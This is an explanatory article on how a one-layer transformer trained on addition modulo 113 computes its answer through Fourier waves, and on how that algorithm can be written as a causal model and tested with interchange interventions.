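# The Fourier algorithm for modular addition as a testable causal model

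## Modular addition, Fourier transforms and causal models

Modular addition is addition on the whole numbers from 0 to P − 1, wrapping round at P, the modulus. The result is the ordinary sum of a and b, minus P if that sum is P or more. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. With P = 113, 70 + 50 makes 120, which wraps round to 7.

Small neural networks can learn modular addition from examples. Since 2022 it has been a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what procedure a trained network carries out by examining its internals. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the best-known account of one such network, which is that it places each number on several circles and adds by rotating. This is a claim about cause and effect inside the network,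 so anyone with a copy of the weights can test it by changing part of the network and observing how the answer changes.

### The task and the main network

With P = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and 113 possible answers. The task is classification, so the network picks one of the 113 answers, as an image classifier picks a label such as "cat". Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. These vectors don't encode order or size, so the vector for 7 is no closer to the vector for 8 than to the vector for 90.

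Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used unstructured symbols of this kind in *Grokking*. They pointed out that addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo a prime p are the same task under different names, and that with such symbols a network cannot distinguish them. So if a trained network's weights rise and fall smoothly over the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that smoothness did not come from the input format.

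The main network of Nanda and colleagues is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a single layer. Its input has three positions for a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each number into 128 values, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the position. Four attention heads then copy information from the first two positions to the third, and each head computes how much weight to give a and b. (The equals sign itself receives between 0.1% and 0.4% of the weight on average, and deleting that share changes nothing.) The result goes to a group of 512 neurons called the MLP. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

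Two more matrices turn the 512 activations into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. No non-linear step separates these two matrices, so they can be multiplied into a single matrix, the neuron-logit map W_L. A bypass also carries information around the neurons to the output. Nanda and colleagues removed it, found accuracy unchanged, and left it out of their analysis.

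They trained this network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 of them, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each consisting of one pass through the training pairs followed by one update of the weights. The optimizer, AdamW, applied weight decay, which shrank every weight slightly toward zero at each update. A weight therefore stayed large only if the training examples kept pushing it away from zero.

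### Grokking

The network's accuracy on the training pairs climbs quickly to 100% while its accuracy on the unseen pairs stays low, as expected of a network that has memorized its examples. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rises sharply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues discovered this behavior and named it grokking. In their featured example, division modulo 97 with half of all pairs in the training set, training accuracy was close to perfect within a thousand steps, and validation accuracy took close to a million to catch up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the two times, which is about a thousand in that case. The delay is shorter for the main network. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a tutorial that reworks the analysis, shows training loss falling below one millionth after a little over 1,000 epochs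 and test loss doing so at around 14,000.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. When a network learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the data, Power and colleagues found that removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the two curves fall at the same time.

Weight decay also matters, though the evidence is more mixed than summaries tend to suggest. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, which pushes a network toward simpler weights. Power and colleagues also found weight decay the most helpful of the interventions they tried, but they turned it off for the million-step run to show how late generalization can begin. Delayed generalization is not specific to arithmetic either. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and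 Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the delay as a competition between the timescales of memorization and generalization, and tests whether measured timescales predict the model size at which grokking starts.

A test pair (a, b) is not entirely "unseen" if its mirror image (b, a) was in the training set, because a + b equals b + a. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with P = 23. At the end of memorization, the network already answered test pairs correctly if their mirror images were in the training set, because it sums the two embeddings before doing anything else and so produces the same output for either order. It failed completely on the other test pairs.

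### Waves on the numbers 0 to P − 1

The discrete Fourier transform is the tool for finding structure in these networks. It rewrites a list of P numbers as a sum of waves. The list might contain the values of one embedding dimension for the inputs 0 to 112. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the list and can be a cosine, cos(w_k n), or a sine, sin(w_k n), where w_k = 2πk/P and n is the position in the list.

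Only half of the frequencies are distinct. At a whole number n,

cos(w_(P−k) n) = cos(2πn − w_k n) = cos(w_k n),

because 2πn is a whole number of turns. The sine only changes sign. Between the whole numbers the two waves differ a great deal, but the network has no inputs there. For lists of real numbers, then, frequencies k and P − k carry the same information, and P = 113 leaves 56 frequencies. One constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines make 113 building blocks, exactly as many as the list has entries. He and colleagues write out the scaling (1/√P for the constant, √(2/P) for the waves) that makes the blocks perpendicular and of unit length. With that scaling the transform is a change of coordinates and loses nothing.

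P = 5 is small enough to do by hand. It has two frequencies.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w_1 n) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| sin(w_1 n) | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |
| cos(w_2 n) | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| sin(w_2 n) | 0 | 0.588 | −0.951 | 0.951 | −0.588 |

The list 3, 1, 0, 0, 1 has a constant part of 1, its average. To get the coefficient of a wave, we multiply the list by the wave entry by entry, add the products, and multiply the sum by 2/5. The coefficient of cos(w_1 n) is 0.4 × (3 + 0.309 + 0.309) = 1.447, and that of cos(w_2 n) is 0.4 × (3 − 0.809 − 0.809) = 0.553. Both sine coefficients are zero because the entries at n = 1 and n = 4 are equal, as are those at n = 2 and n = 3. As a check, the constant part and the two cosine terms add up to 1 + 1.447 + 0.553 = 3 at n = 0, which matches the first entry of the list.

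Any list of numbers has a Fourier transform, so one can always write a network's weights as waves. A sparse transform, with a handful of large coefficients and the rest close to zero, would be surprising, because the transform of a list of random numbers spreads over all the coefficients. For prime P, the task also favors no frequency over any other, because multiplying every number by 2, modulo P, keeps the addition table true but turns each wave into a wave of another frequency.

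Most quantities inside the network depend on both inputs, so they need a two-dimensional Fourier transform. We can refold the list of one neuron's activations on all 12,769 input pairs into a 113 by 113 table, with a down the side and b along the top. Balcells calls this refolding the conceptual leap of the exercise and the hardest part to absorb. Each building block is now a product of one block in a and one block in b, such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b), and there are again as many blocks as table cells.

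With P = 5 the table has 25 cells. Fill each one with cos(w_1(a + b)). The school identity for the cosine of a sum says that

cos(w_1(a + b)) = cos(w_1 a) cos(w_1 b) − sin(w_1 a) sin(w_1 b),

so two of the 25 coefficients are non-zero and the other 23 vanish. For a = 3 and b = 4, the right-hand side is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809. The sum 3 + 4 wraps round to 2, and the table of waves gives −0.809 for cos(w_1 n) at n = 2. The wrapping took care of itself. That is the attraction of waves for this task: a wave with a whole number of cycles over P steps has the same value at 7 as at 2.

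### Loss, chance level and variance explained

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss on one question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, and the loss over a set of questions is the average. Uniform guessing gives every answer a probability of 1/113, so its loss is ln 113, about 4.73. A model can only have a higher loss if it is confident in wrong answers. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3.

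The intact main network has a test loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the typical probability it assigns to the right answer falls short of 1 by a few parts in ten million. A large relative change from such a low baseline can mean little, so a percentage change in loss needs the absolute figure next to it. For example, zeroing the bypass around the neurons nearly quadrupled the loss, to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, without changing accuracy.

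The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, measures how well a proposed formula fits a quantity inside the network. It is 1 minus the ratio of the formula's average squared error to the quantity's variance. In the P = 5 example, the list 3, 1, 0, 0, 1 has variance 1.2. The constant and the first cosine together leave an average squared error of 0.153, so their FVE is about 87%. Adding the second cosine raises the FVE to 100%.

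FVE does not always track loss. Adding the same amount to all 113 logits for one question doesn't change any probability, but it does change the variance that a formula has to explain. A formula with an FVE of 95% might also miss the small differences that separate the right answer from the runner-up. A good fit is therefore a reason to replace the original quantity in the network with the formula and measure the loss again.

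### Causal models and interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for stating what it would mean for a network to carry out a given algorithm. It defines a causal model as a set of variables, the possible values of each, and one mechanism per variable, which is a function that sets the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant.

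One of their examples has two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9, with 0 as its default, and Y is True when X is greater than 5 and False otherwise. An intervention that sets X to 8 makes Y True, but an intervention that sets Y to True leaves X at 0, because the mechanism of X takes no input from Y. A list of observed pairs of X and Y would not reveal this asymmetry, because the statistical association between X and Y is symmetric.

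A neural network is already a causal model, with its activations as variables and its weights fixing the mechanisms. We know every mechanism exactly and can set any variable to any value. But a model with hundreds of variables, each a weighted sum of many others, is too complicated for a person to understand. Causal abstraction relates this large model to a small, readable one. It starts from an alignment, which assigns a separate group of network variables to each variable of the small model, along with a rule for translating the group's values. Some parts of the network may be left unassigned. The small model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the small model.

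Researchers check this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and save the activations of the group aligned with some variable. They then run the network on another input, the base, and partway through overwrite that group's activations with the saved values. Finally, they make the corresponding swap in the small model and compare the two models' outputs.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate it on a puzzle about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True when both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes Y1, whether the first pair matches, and Y2, whether the second pair matches, then checks whether Y1 equals Y2. Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the output is False. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the first pair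 does not match. Copying Y1 from the source to the base makes Y1 and Y2 both False, so the algorithm returns True. If a network works this way, copying over the activations aligned with Y1 must also switch its output from False to True, even though its input is unchanged. For a small network with handmade weights, Geiger and colleagues verified this agreement across all interchanges, including the 531,441 that take Y1 from one source and Y2 from another.

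Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchanges on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source and base are always the same input, the interchange changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Perfect test accuracy on modular addition is therefore the weakest case of this test, and every correct algorithm passes it.

An interchange also has an advantage over zeroing a group of neurons, which may produce a state that no input causes and so make the network's failure hard to interpret. An interchange uses only values that the group takes on some input, though their combination with activations in the rest of the network can still be new.

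The aligned group need not be a set of whole neurons, because a quantity may lie along a direction that involves many of them. In that case, one first rotates the coordinates and then makes the exchange in the rotated coordinates. This matters for waves because a single neuron can hold a mixture of a sine and a cosine.

### A pattern in the weights as a hypothesis

When Geiger and colleagues turn from the handmade network to one trained on the shapes puzzle, they note that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. The weights of a network trained on modular addition, however, do show a pattern. In 2022, Power and colleagues plotted the output layer of such a network in two dimensions, and joining each number to the one 8 further on traced an orderly line. They offered such plots as a source of intuition, which seems right, because an orderly arrangement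 of the answers is compatible with many ways of arriving at the correct one, including a lookup table.

Nanda and colleagues were similarly careful and called the periodicity they found "suggestive evidence". A pattern can be plainly visible in the weights without contributing much to the answer. In their own network, for example, the embedding contains six frequencies of appreciable size, but only five seem to play much part later on.

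The weights can also look different when the computation is the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same periodic computation for modular addition in circuits that range from concentrated to nearly fully distributed, depending on the learning rule used in training. A circuit's sparsity may therefore result from the learning rule.

The pattern does supply a good guess. Testing it requires naming the intermediate quantities the network supposedly computes, specifying where in the network each one is, and predicting the output when one is replaced with its value from a different input.

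## From key frequencies in the weights to a trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) described this guess at the algorithm in an online write-up in August 2022, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which grew into the 2023 paper. Lieberum had noticed that the network's activations and weights were strongly periodic, and Nanda worked out the rest. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he spent a week and a half staring at the weights and another week or two refining the answer, which seemed obvious only afterwards. He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had independently come up with the same algorithm.

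Nanda's talk slides, *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics*, start from other researchers' two-dimensional plots of trained embeddings and then apply the Fourier transform. In some of those plots, the numbers lie on a circle. Plotting cos(w_k n) against sin(w_k n) also gives a circle, which suggests that the embedding stores both waves for some frequency k.

### Six frequencies in the embedding

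Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each of the embedding's 128 dimensions over the 113 numbers. They then calculated the norm of the coefficients at each frequency, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Six of the 56 frequencies had an appreciable norm, and the rest were close to zero.

Sines and cosines are easy to store because each wave is just 113 values, one for each possible input. Nanda pointed out on the AXRP podcast that any other function of the input would be equally easy to store.

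Of the six frequencies in the embedding, only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) play a significant part later in the network. The sixth does little for the answer but is still in the embedding after 40,000 epochs of weight decay, which one would expect to remove a frequency the network barely uses. Nanda and Lieberum had already noticed the extra frequency in 2022 and did not know why it was there.

### Waves in the attention, the neurons and the logits

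The same periodicity turns up at every later stage. Within each attention head, the share of the weight that goes to a closely follows

0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)),

with one frequency per head and two fitted constants. When a equals b, each gets half. One head uses frequency 35, one uses 52 and two use 42. The formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in each head's share.

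The neurons behave similarly. For example, the first neuron's activations, laid out as a 113 by 113 table, repeat at frequency 42 along both axes.

Nanda and colleagues took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits over a and b and combined the results for all 113 answers. Only 20 of the 12,769 Fourier components had an appreciable size. For each of the five key frequencies, these are the four products of a sine or cosine in a with a sine or cosine in b, both at that frequency.

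Part of this pattern follows from the task. Any function of a + b alone, modulo P, breaks down into a constant and products at matching frequencies, so a network that adds correctly should come close to that form whatever its method. However, the task does not require the network to use only five frequencies rather than 56.

### Ten directions in the neuron-logit map

The most informative matrix is the neuron-logit map W_L. Each column gives the amount by which one neuron raises or lowers each answer's logit. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of every column along the answers. For each wave, this yields 512 numbers, one per neuron, that give how much of that wave the neuron adds to the logits. These numbers form the vector u_k for cos(w_k c) and v_k for sin(w_k c).

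Rebuilding W_L from ten lists, two for each of the five frequencies, leaves a remainder whose norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is under 0.55% of the norm of W_L, or about 0.003% in terms of squared size. A matrix of this shape can have a rank of up to 113, meaning 113 independent patterns of output. W_L has a rank of roughly 10, so the neurons can change the logits in only about ten independent ways.

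Nanda and colleagues also identify a network's key frequencies this way, reading them from W_L rather than from the embedding. This seems the better choice because, if we ignore the path that bypasses the neurons, everything that affects the answer has to pass through W_L. A frequency missing from W_L therefore cannot contribute a wave to the logits.

Write m for the list of 512 activations on some question. The logit of answer c is then approximately

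Σ_k [(u_k · m) cos(w_k c) + (v_k · m) sin(w_k c)],

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. On any one question, the logits are therefore a sum of five waves over the possible answers, and the ten dot products set the height and position of their peaks. For every wave to peak at the right answer, u_k · m has to be a positive multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)), and v_k · m the same multiple of sin(w_k(a + b)). The weights thus lead to a prediction about the activations.

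### The algorithm in full

Nanda and colleagues call the proposed procedure Fourier multiplication. It has four steps:

1. For each key frequency k, look up cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b). The embedding does this.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). The attention heads and neurons do this. With C and S short for the cosine and sine that step 1 looked up for each number, the addition formulas are
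   cosine of the sum = C_a C_b − S_a S_b,
   sine of the sum = S_a C_b + C_a S_b.
3. For each possible answer c, compute
   cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c).
4. Add the results over the key frequencies, each with its own positive weight, and pick the answer with the highest total.

W_L carries out the last two steps together. Both are linear, because cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the weights can store. Only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, which makes it the hard part for a network built mostly from weighted sums.

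Geometrically, each number is a rotation. At frequency 14, the number n is a rotation through 14n/113 of a circle. For example, 70 + 50 is 7 modulo 113. The rotation for 70 is 980/113 of a circle, or 76/113 without the whole turns, and the rotation for 50 is likewise 22/113. Adding the two rotations gives 98/113, which is the rotation for 7.

The addition formulas give the same result without computing any angles. For 70 the cosine is −0.468 and the sine is −0.884, and for 50 they are 0.341 and 0.940. The cosine of the sum is (−0.468)(0.341) − (−0.884)(0.940) = 0.672, which is the cosine of 98/113 of a turn. The sine addition formula similarly gives −0.741. Step 3 then rotates backwards by the angle for each candidate c. If c is 7, the rotations cancel and the cosine is 1. Any other c leaves some rotation, so the cosine is smaller.

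### Why several frequencies

One frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a narrow margin. The next table scores four candidate answers to 70 + 50, weighting all five frequencies equally for simplicity.

| Candidate | Distance from 7 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
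| 15 | 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so 15 sits right beside 7 on the circle and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same eight steps end almost opposite the starting point, and 15 scores −0.990. Adding the two waves eliminates 15 as a rival but leaves 23, which does well on both. Frequency 52 brings 23 down. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for that last value. But 52 × 16 leaves a remainder of 41 on division by 113, and the cosine of 41/113 of a turn is −0.65, which helps their argument slightly.)

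The waves all peak together at the right answer (constructive interference) and partly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, no wrong answer scores higher than the two at distance 16, which score 2.41 below the right answer.

With a single wave of height 1, the correct answer's logit would exceed the next highest by only 0.0015. This is true at every frequency because 113 is prime, so some wrong answer is always within 1/113 of a whole number of turns from the correct one. To reach the main network's test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a single wave would need a height of about 10,000 in the logits, while five equal waves need about 7 each. Weight decay heavily penalizes the large weights that a single wave would require.

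McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a general version. Suppose a network adds m waves of equal height whose frequencies are drawn at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads all others by more than δm if

m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For P = 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the lead exceeds 10% of the maximum score. The bound is loose, since the lead in the example above is 48% of the maximum. Under this bound, the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so a much larger modulus needs only a few more. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli spanning several orders of magnitude and found that the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve. Single-frequency networks were rare and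 appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

### How closely the formulas fit

The dot product u_k · m should be the same for the input pairs (8, 0) and (4, 4), because they have the same sum. This example comes from the online notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*. Nanda and colleagues computed all ten dot products on every input pair, took their two-dimensional Fourier transforms, and measured how well a single term in a + b reproduced each one.

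| k | Coefficient of cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) in u_k · m | Coefficient of sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b) in u_k · m | FVE of u_k · m by cos(w_k(a + b)) | FVE of v_k · m by sin(w_k(a + b)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The addition formula requires the two coefficients in each row to be equal and opposite, and they nearly are. Even the mismatch at frequency 52 only adds a wave in a − b that accounts for under 0.2% of the variance. Most of the missing 2 to 7% must therefore lie in other waves, which the fit does not identify.

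The logits are a harder test. There are 113 for each of 12,769 input pairs, about 1.44 million in all, and Nanda and colleagues fitted them with five coefficients, one for each cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The fit explains 95% of the variance. Replacing the logits with this formula lowers the loss, so the other 5% does not seem to help.

The error left by the formula's fit may still be more than noise. In the formula, each wave's height is the same for every input. If the heights varied between inputs while the peaks stayed at a + b, the formula would fit less well, but every answer could still be right.

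Nanda and colleagues fitted individual neurons with a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Its nine terms are a constant, four single waves (a sine and a cosine in each input) and four products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, the polynomial explains more than 85% of the variance. The columns of W_L fall into the same frequency groups as these neurons. For example, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through cos(w_14 c) and sin(w_14 c), so this part of the network processes the frequencies nearly separately.

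The other 79 neurons fall below the threshold, and up to 15% of the variance in each neuron above it is unexplained. Nanda and Lieberum had described a group of neurons that matched no frequency and were active on every input, so the ReLU had no effect on them, but they were not sure what these neurons were for.

A neuron could also pass the threshold without containing any products, since one that only added cos(w_k a) and cos(w_k b) would fit the nine-term polynomial perfectly. Nanda told AXRP that of the nine directions in a cluster of neurons, only the two for cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) matter for the logits. Most of a neuron's high FVE can therefore come from terms that cancel out before the output.

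### The route from inputs to sum

Most of these fits concern the end of the computation. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* objects that they show only that a + b exists by the end of the network, which the network's accuracy had already established, and not how the network computes it. The first part of this objection is a little harsh, because accuracy alone doesn't imply that the network represents the sum as five pairs of waves. But the second part seems right. W_L, the ten dot products and the logits could look exactly as they do now if the neurons had memorized all 12,769 sums and output the matching sines and cosines.

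The waves in the embedding and the attention make such a lookup table implausible. They do not rule it out, because a wave can be present without being used, as the sixth frequency is. They also do not show where the multiplication happens. No attention head follows frequency 14 or 41, yet the sums for both frequencies appear at the output, so attention weights that track a single matching frequency cannot account for all of the multiplication.

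McCracken and colleagues found that the input to most first-layer neurons is close to a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b, with no product. In their view, Nanda and colleagues had not explained why products appear after the ReLU. The nine-term polynomial describes a neuron's output equally well whether the product was formed before the neuron or inside it.

### Other networks and other bases

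Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave similar results. Each had three or four key frequencies, mostly different ones, and the fits to the dot products ranged from 92.7% to 99.3%. The algorithm therefore does not depend on the particular frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

When Nanda and colleagues varied the training set-up, the fits became less uniform. A network trained on 80% of the pairs had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41. Its dot products fitted well, at 94.1% on average, but the cosine formula explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits. It still got more than 99.95% of the test pairs right. How well the network appears to match the algorithm therefore depends on which quantity one fits, and its accuracy doesn't show how close the match is.

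Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, are a harder case. The Gini coefficient measures how sparse a spectrum is, from 0 when all frequencies have equal size to nearly 1 when a few dominate. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 for the embeddings of networks trained with weight decay, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 for those trained with dropout. Two of the dropout networks still had a test loss below 10⁻⁸, better than the main network's. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout favors redundancy and that these networks may need longer training. They conclude that every network that generalized after training with weight decay uses "some variation" of the algorithm, a looser claim than they make for the main network.

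A spectrum can also look dense because the analyst chose the wrong basis. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer, with the same settings, to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported that multiplication networks use all frequencies, and Nguyen's network appears to do so in the ordinary Fourier basis. Its embedding has a Gini coefficient of 0.07, and none of its 512 neurons has more than 85% of its Fourier energy at a single frequency.

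Nguyen then analyzed the same weights with the numbers in a different order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, modulo 112. Sorting the numbers by exponent therefore turns the multiplication table into an addition table. In that order, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.58, the embedding has four key frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons pass the 85% mark.

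For ordinary addition, the natural order of the numbers happens to be the right one, so this problem never arose. In general, the choice of basis is part of the hypothesis, and a dense spectrum is weak evidence that a network has no simple algorithm. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten prime moduli from 59 to 113, and the same mechanism in about 80% of random initializations at 113. Like most of the evidence in this section, the evidence for that mechanism consists of spectra and fits, so it also leaves open how the neurons form their products.

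## The algorithm written as a causal model

The four steps of Fourier multiplication become a causal model once each intermediate quantity has an equation and a place in the network. Nanda and colleagues matched the steps to components of the network and checked the match with fits and ablations, but they did not write the algorithm as a causal model or use the language of causal abstraction. The causal model below reconstructs their algorithm and makes some predictions that they did not.

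### Variables, equations and locations

The inputs are a and b, each a number from 0 to 112. Every key frequency k then has three variables, each of which is a pair of numbers:

A_k = (cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a))

B_k = (cos(w_k b), sin(w_k b))

S_k = (cos(w_k(a + b)), sin(w_k(a + b)))

The last line gives the value of S_k on an ordinary run, but its mechanism has to work from A_k and B_k alone. If A_k = (x, y) and B_k = (x′, y′), the addition formulas give

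S_k = (xx′ − yy′, yx′ + xy′).

Finally, write S_k = (p_k, q_k), and let h_k be the height of the wave at frequency k. The logit of answer c is

L_c = Σ_k h_k [p_k cos(w_k c) + q_k sin(w_k c)],

and the output is the c with the highest logit.

These equations also rule out some influences. S_14 depends only on A_14 and B_14, so changing A_35 must not change S_14. Once the five S_k are fixed, a and b have no further effect on the answer.

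| Variable | Where it should sit in the network |
|---|---|
| A_k | The embedding at the first position, in the plane spanned by its cosine and sine directions for frequency k |
| B_k | The same plane at the second position |
| S_k | The 512 neurons, as the dot products u_k · m and v_k · m, up to the factor h_k |
| L_c | The logits |

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) measures these planes in the public copy of the main network. At each key frequency, the embedding places the 113 numbers on an ellipse whose long axis is at most 2.7% longer than its short axis, so treating each number as a point on a circle is accurate. The directions u_k and v_k are also nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length.

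The alignment has no variable for the attention weights, the bypass around the neurons, or anything in the neurons outside the ten directions that W_L reads. It also omits the embedding's sixth frequency, which Fuentes and colleagues identify as 31. Causal abstraction allows parts of the network to be left out, provided they don't disrupt the relations between the variables that the model includes.

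### Swapping some frequencies between two sums

Ablating S_k shows how much the network's performance depends on it. If the network needs frequency k, performance should drop whatever S_k represents. An interchange is a stricter test because the causal model has to predict which answer the network will give instead.

Take (50, 70) as the base input, with the answer 7, and (20, 37) as the source, with the answer 57. Suppose we carry S_k over from the source for some frequencies and leave the others as they are. Each wave we carry over peaks at 57, and each wave we leave peaks at 7. The two answers are 50 apart, so a wave that peaks at one of them has the value cos(50w_k) at the other. With all heights equal to 1, these values are:

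| k | 50k modulo 113 | cos(50w_k) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 22 | 0.341 |
| 35 | 55 | −0.997 |
| 41 | 16 | 0.630 |
| 42 | 66 | −0.864 |
| 52 | 1 | 0.998 |

If we carry over S_35 and S_42, the scores are

answer 7: 1 + 1 + 1 − 0.997 − 0.864 = 1.14,

answer 57: 1 + 1 + 0.341 + 0.630 + 0.998 = 3.97.

If we carry over S_14 and S_52 instead, they are

answer 7: 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.341 + 0.998 = 4.34,

answer 57: 1 + 1 − 0.997 + 0.630 − 0.864 = 0.77.

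So the first swap should change the answer to 57, and the second should leave it at 7. In both cases three of the five waves still peak at 7, so a majority vote among the frequencies would give 7 both times. The algorithm gives 57 after the first swap because frequencies 14, 41 and 52 all score 57 fairly well, while 35 and 42 score 7 very badly.

To be sure of the predicted answer, we also have to check the other 111 candidates. None of them scores highest in the two swaps above. But if we carry over S_35 and S_41, the highest-scoring candidate is 96, which is not the answer to either question.

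| Carried over | Score of 7 | Score of 57 | Best other answer | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.00 | 0.11 | 23 and 104, with 2.59 | 7 |
| S_35 and S_42 | 1.14 | 3.97 | 70, with 3.45 | 57 |
| S_14 and S_52 | 4.34 | 0.77 | 98, with 3.38 | 7 |
| S_35 and S_41 | 2.63 | 2.48 | 96, with 4.29 | 96 |
| All five | 0.11 | 5.00 | 41 and 73, with 2.59 | 57 |

In the fits by Nanda and colleagues, the heights of the main network's waves range from about 42 at frequency 35 to about 67 at frequency 42. Using these heights instead of equal ones changes the scores but not the predicted outputs.

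The shift in the answer depends only on the gap between the two sums and on the set of frequencies carried over. With 112 possible gaps and 30 ways to carry over some but not all of the frequencies, the causal model makes 3,360 predictions. Each must hold for every pair of questions with that gap.

In the network, we would record u_k · m and v_k · m on the source input, then adjust the base activations until the chosen dot products match those values and the rest are unchanged. This version of the test is weak because everything after the neurons is linear, so the fits to the dot products and to W_L already nearly determine the result. We would expect the swap to succeed, so a success would add fairly little evidence.

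A swap in the embedding would be a harder test. We could replace the parts of 50's embedding at frequencies 35 and 42 with those of 100. Because 100 + 70 wraps round to 57, the causal model gives the same scores as before and again predicts 57. But the altered values now have to pass through the attention heads and the ReLU. In three of the four heads, the attention weights depend on frequency 35 or 42, and those weights affect how much of every frequency passes through. The swap could therefore change S_14, which should stay the same under the causal model's equations.

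### The closest published experiments

No published experiment seems to have made either swap on a network trained for modular addition. Recent checks of the algorithm, such as those in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still work by keeping or removing whole frequencies.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, came close to testing the Fourier algorithm as a causal model. They mixed two artificial tasks into the training data of language models: addition modulo 100 and deciding which of two tokens came first in a hidden order. For the ordering task, they ran interchange interventions, replacing one token's place in the order with another's. In 96% of cases, the language model gave the answer that a simple causal model predicted. For modular addition, they only counted the Fourier frequencies present in the activations, and cited earlier work for the claim that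 trained networks use them.

Fuentes and colleagues intervened on the main network but did not swap values between inputs. They replaced both numbers' embeddings with their components at a single key frequency, then read off the two dot products for that frequency. This isolates the step from A_k and B_k to S_k and lets the inputs vary continuously.

Turning the first input forward by some angle and the second back by the same angle changed S_k by a median of 77% to 138% of the size of the output, depending on the frequency. Exact multiplication would have left S_k unchanged, just as 51 + 69 equals 50 + 70. The network also typically mapped a tiny circle of first inputs to an ellipse about twice as long as it was wide, whereas exact multiplication would produce another circle.

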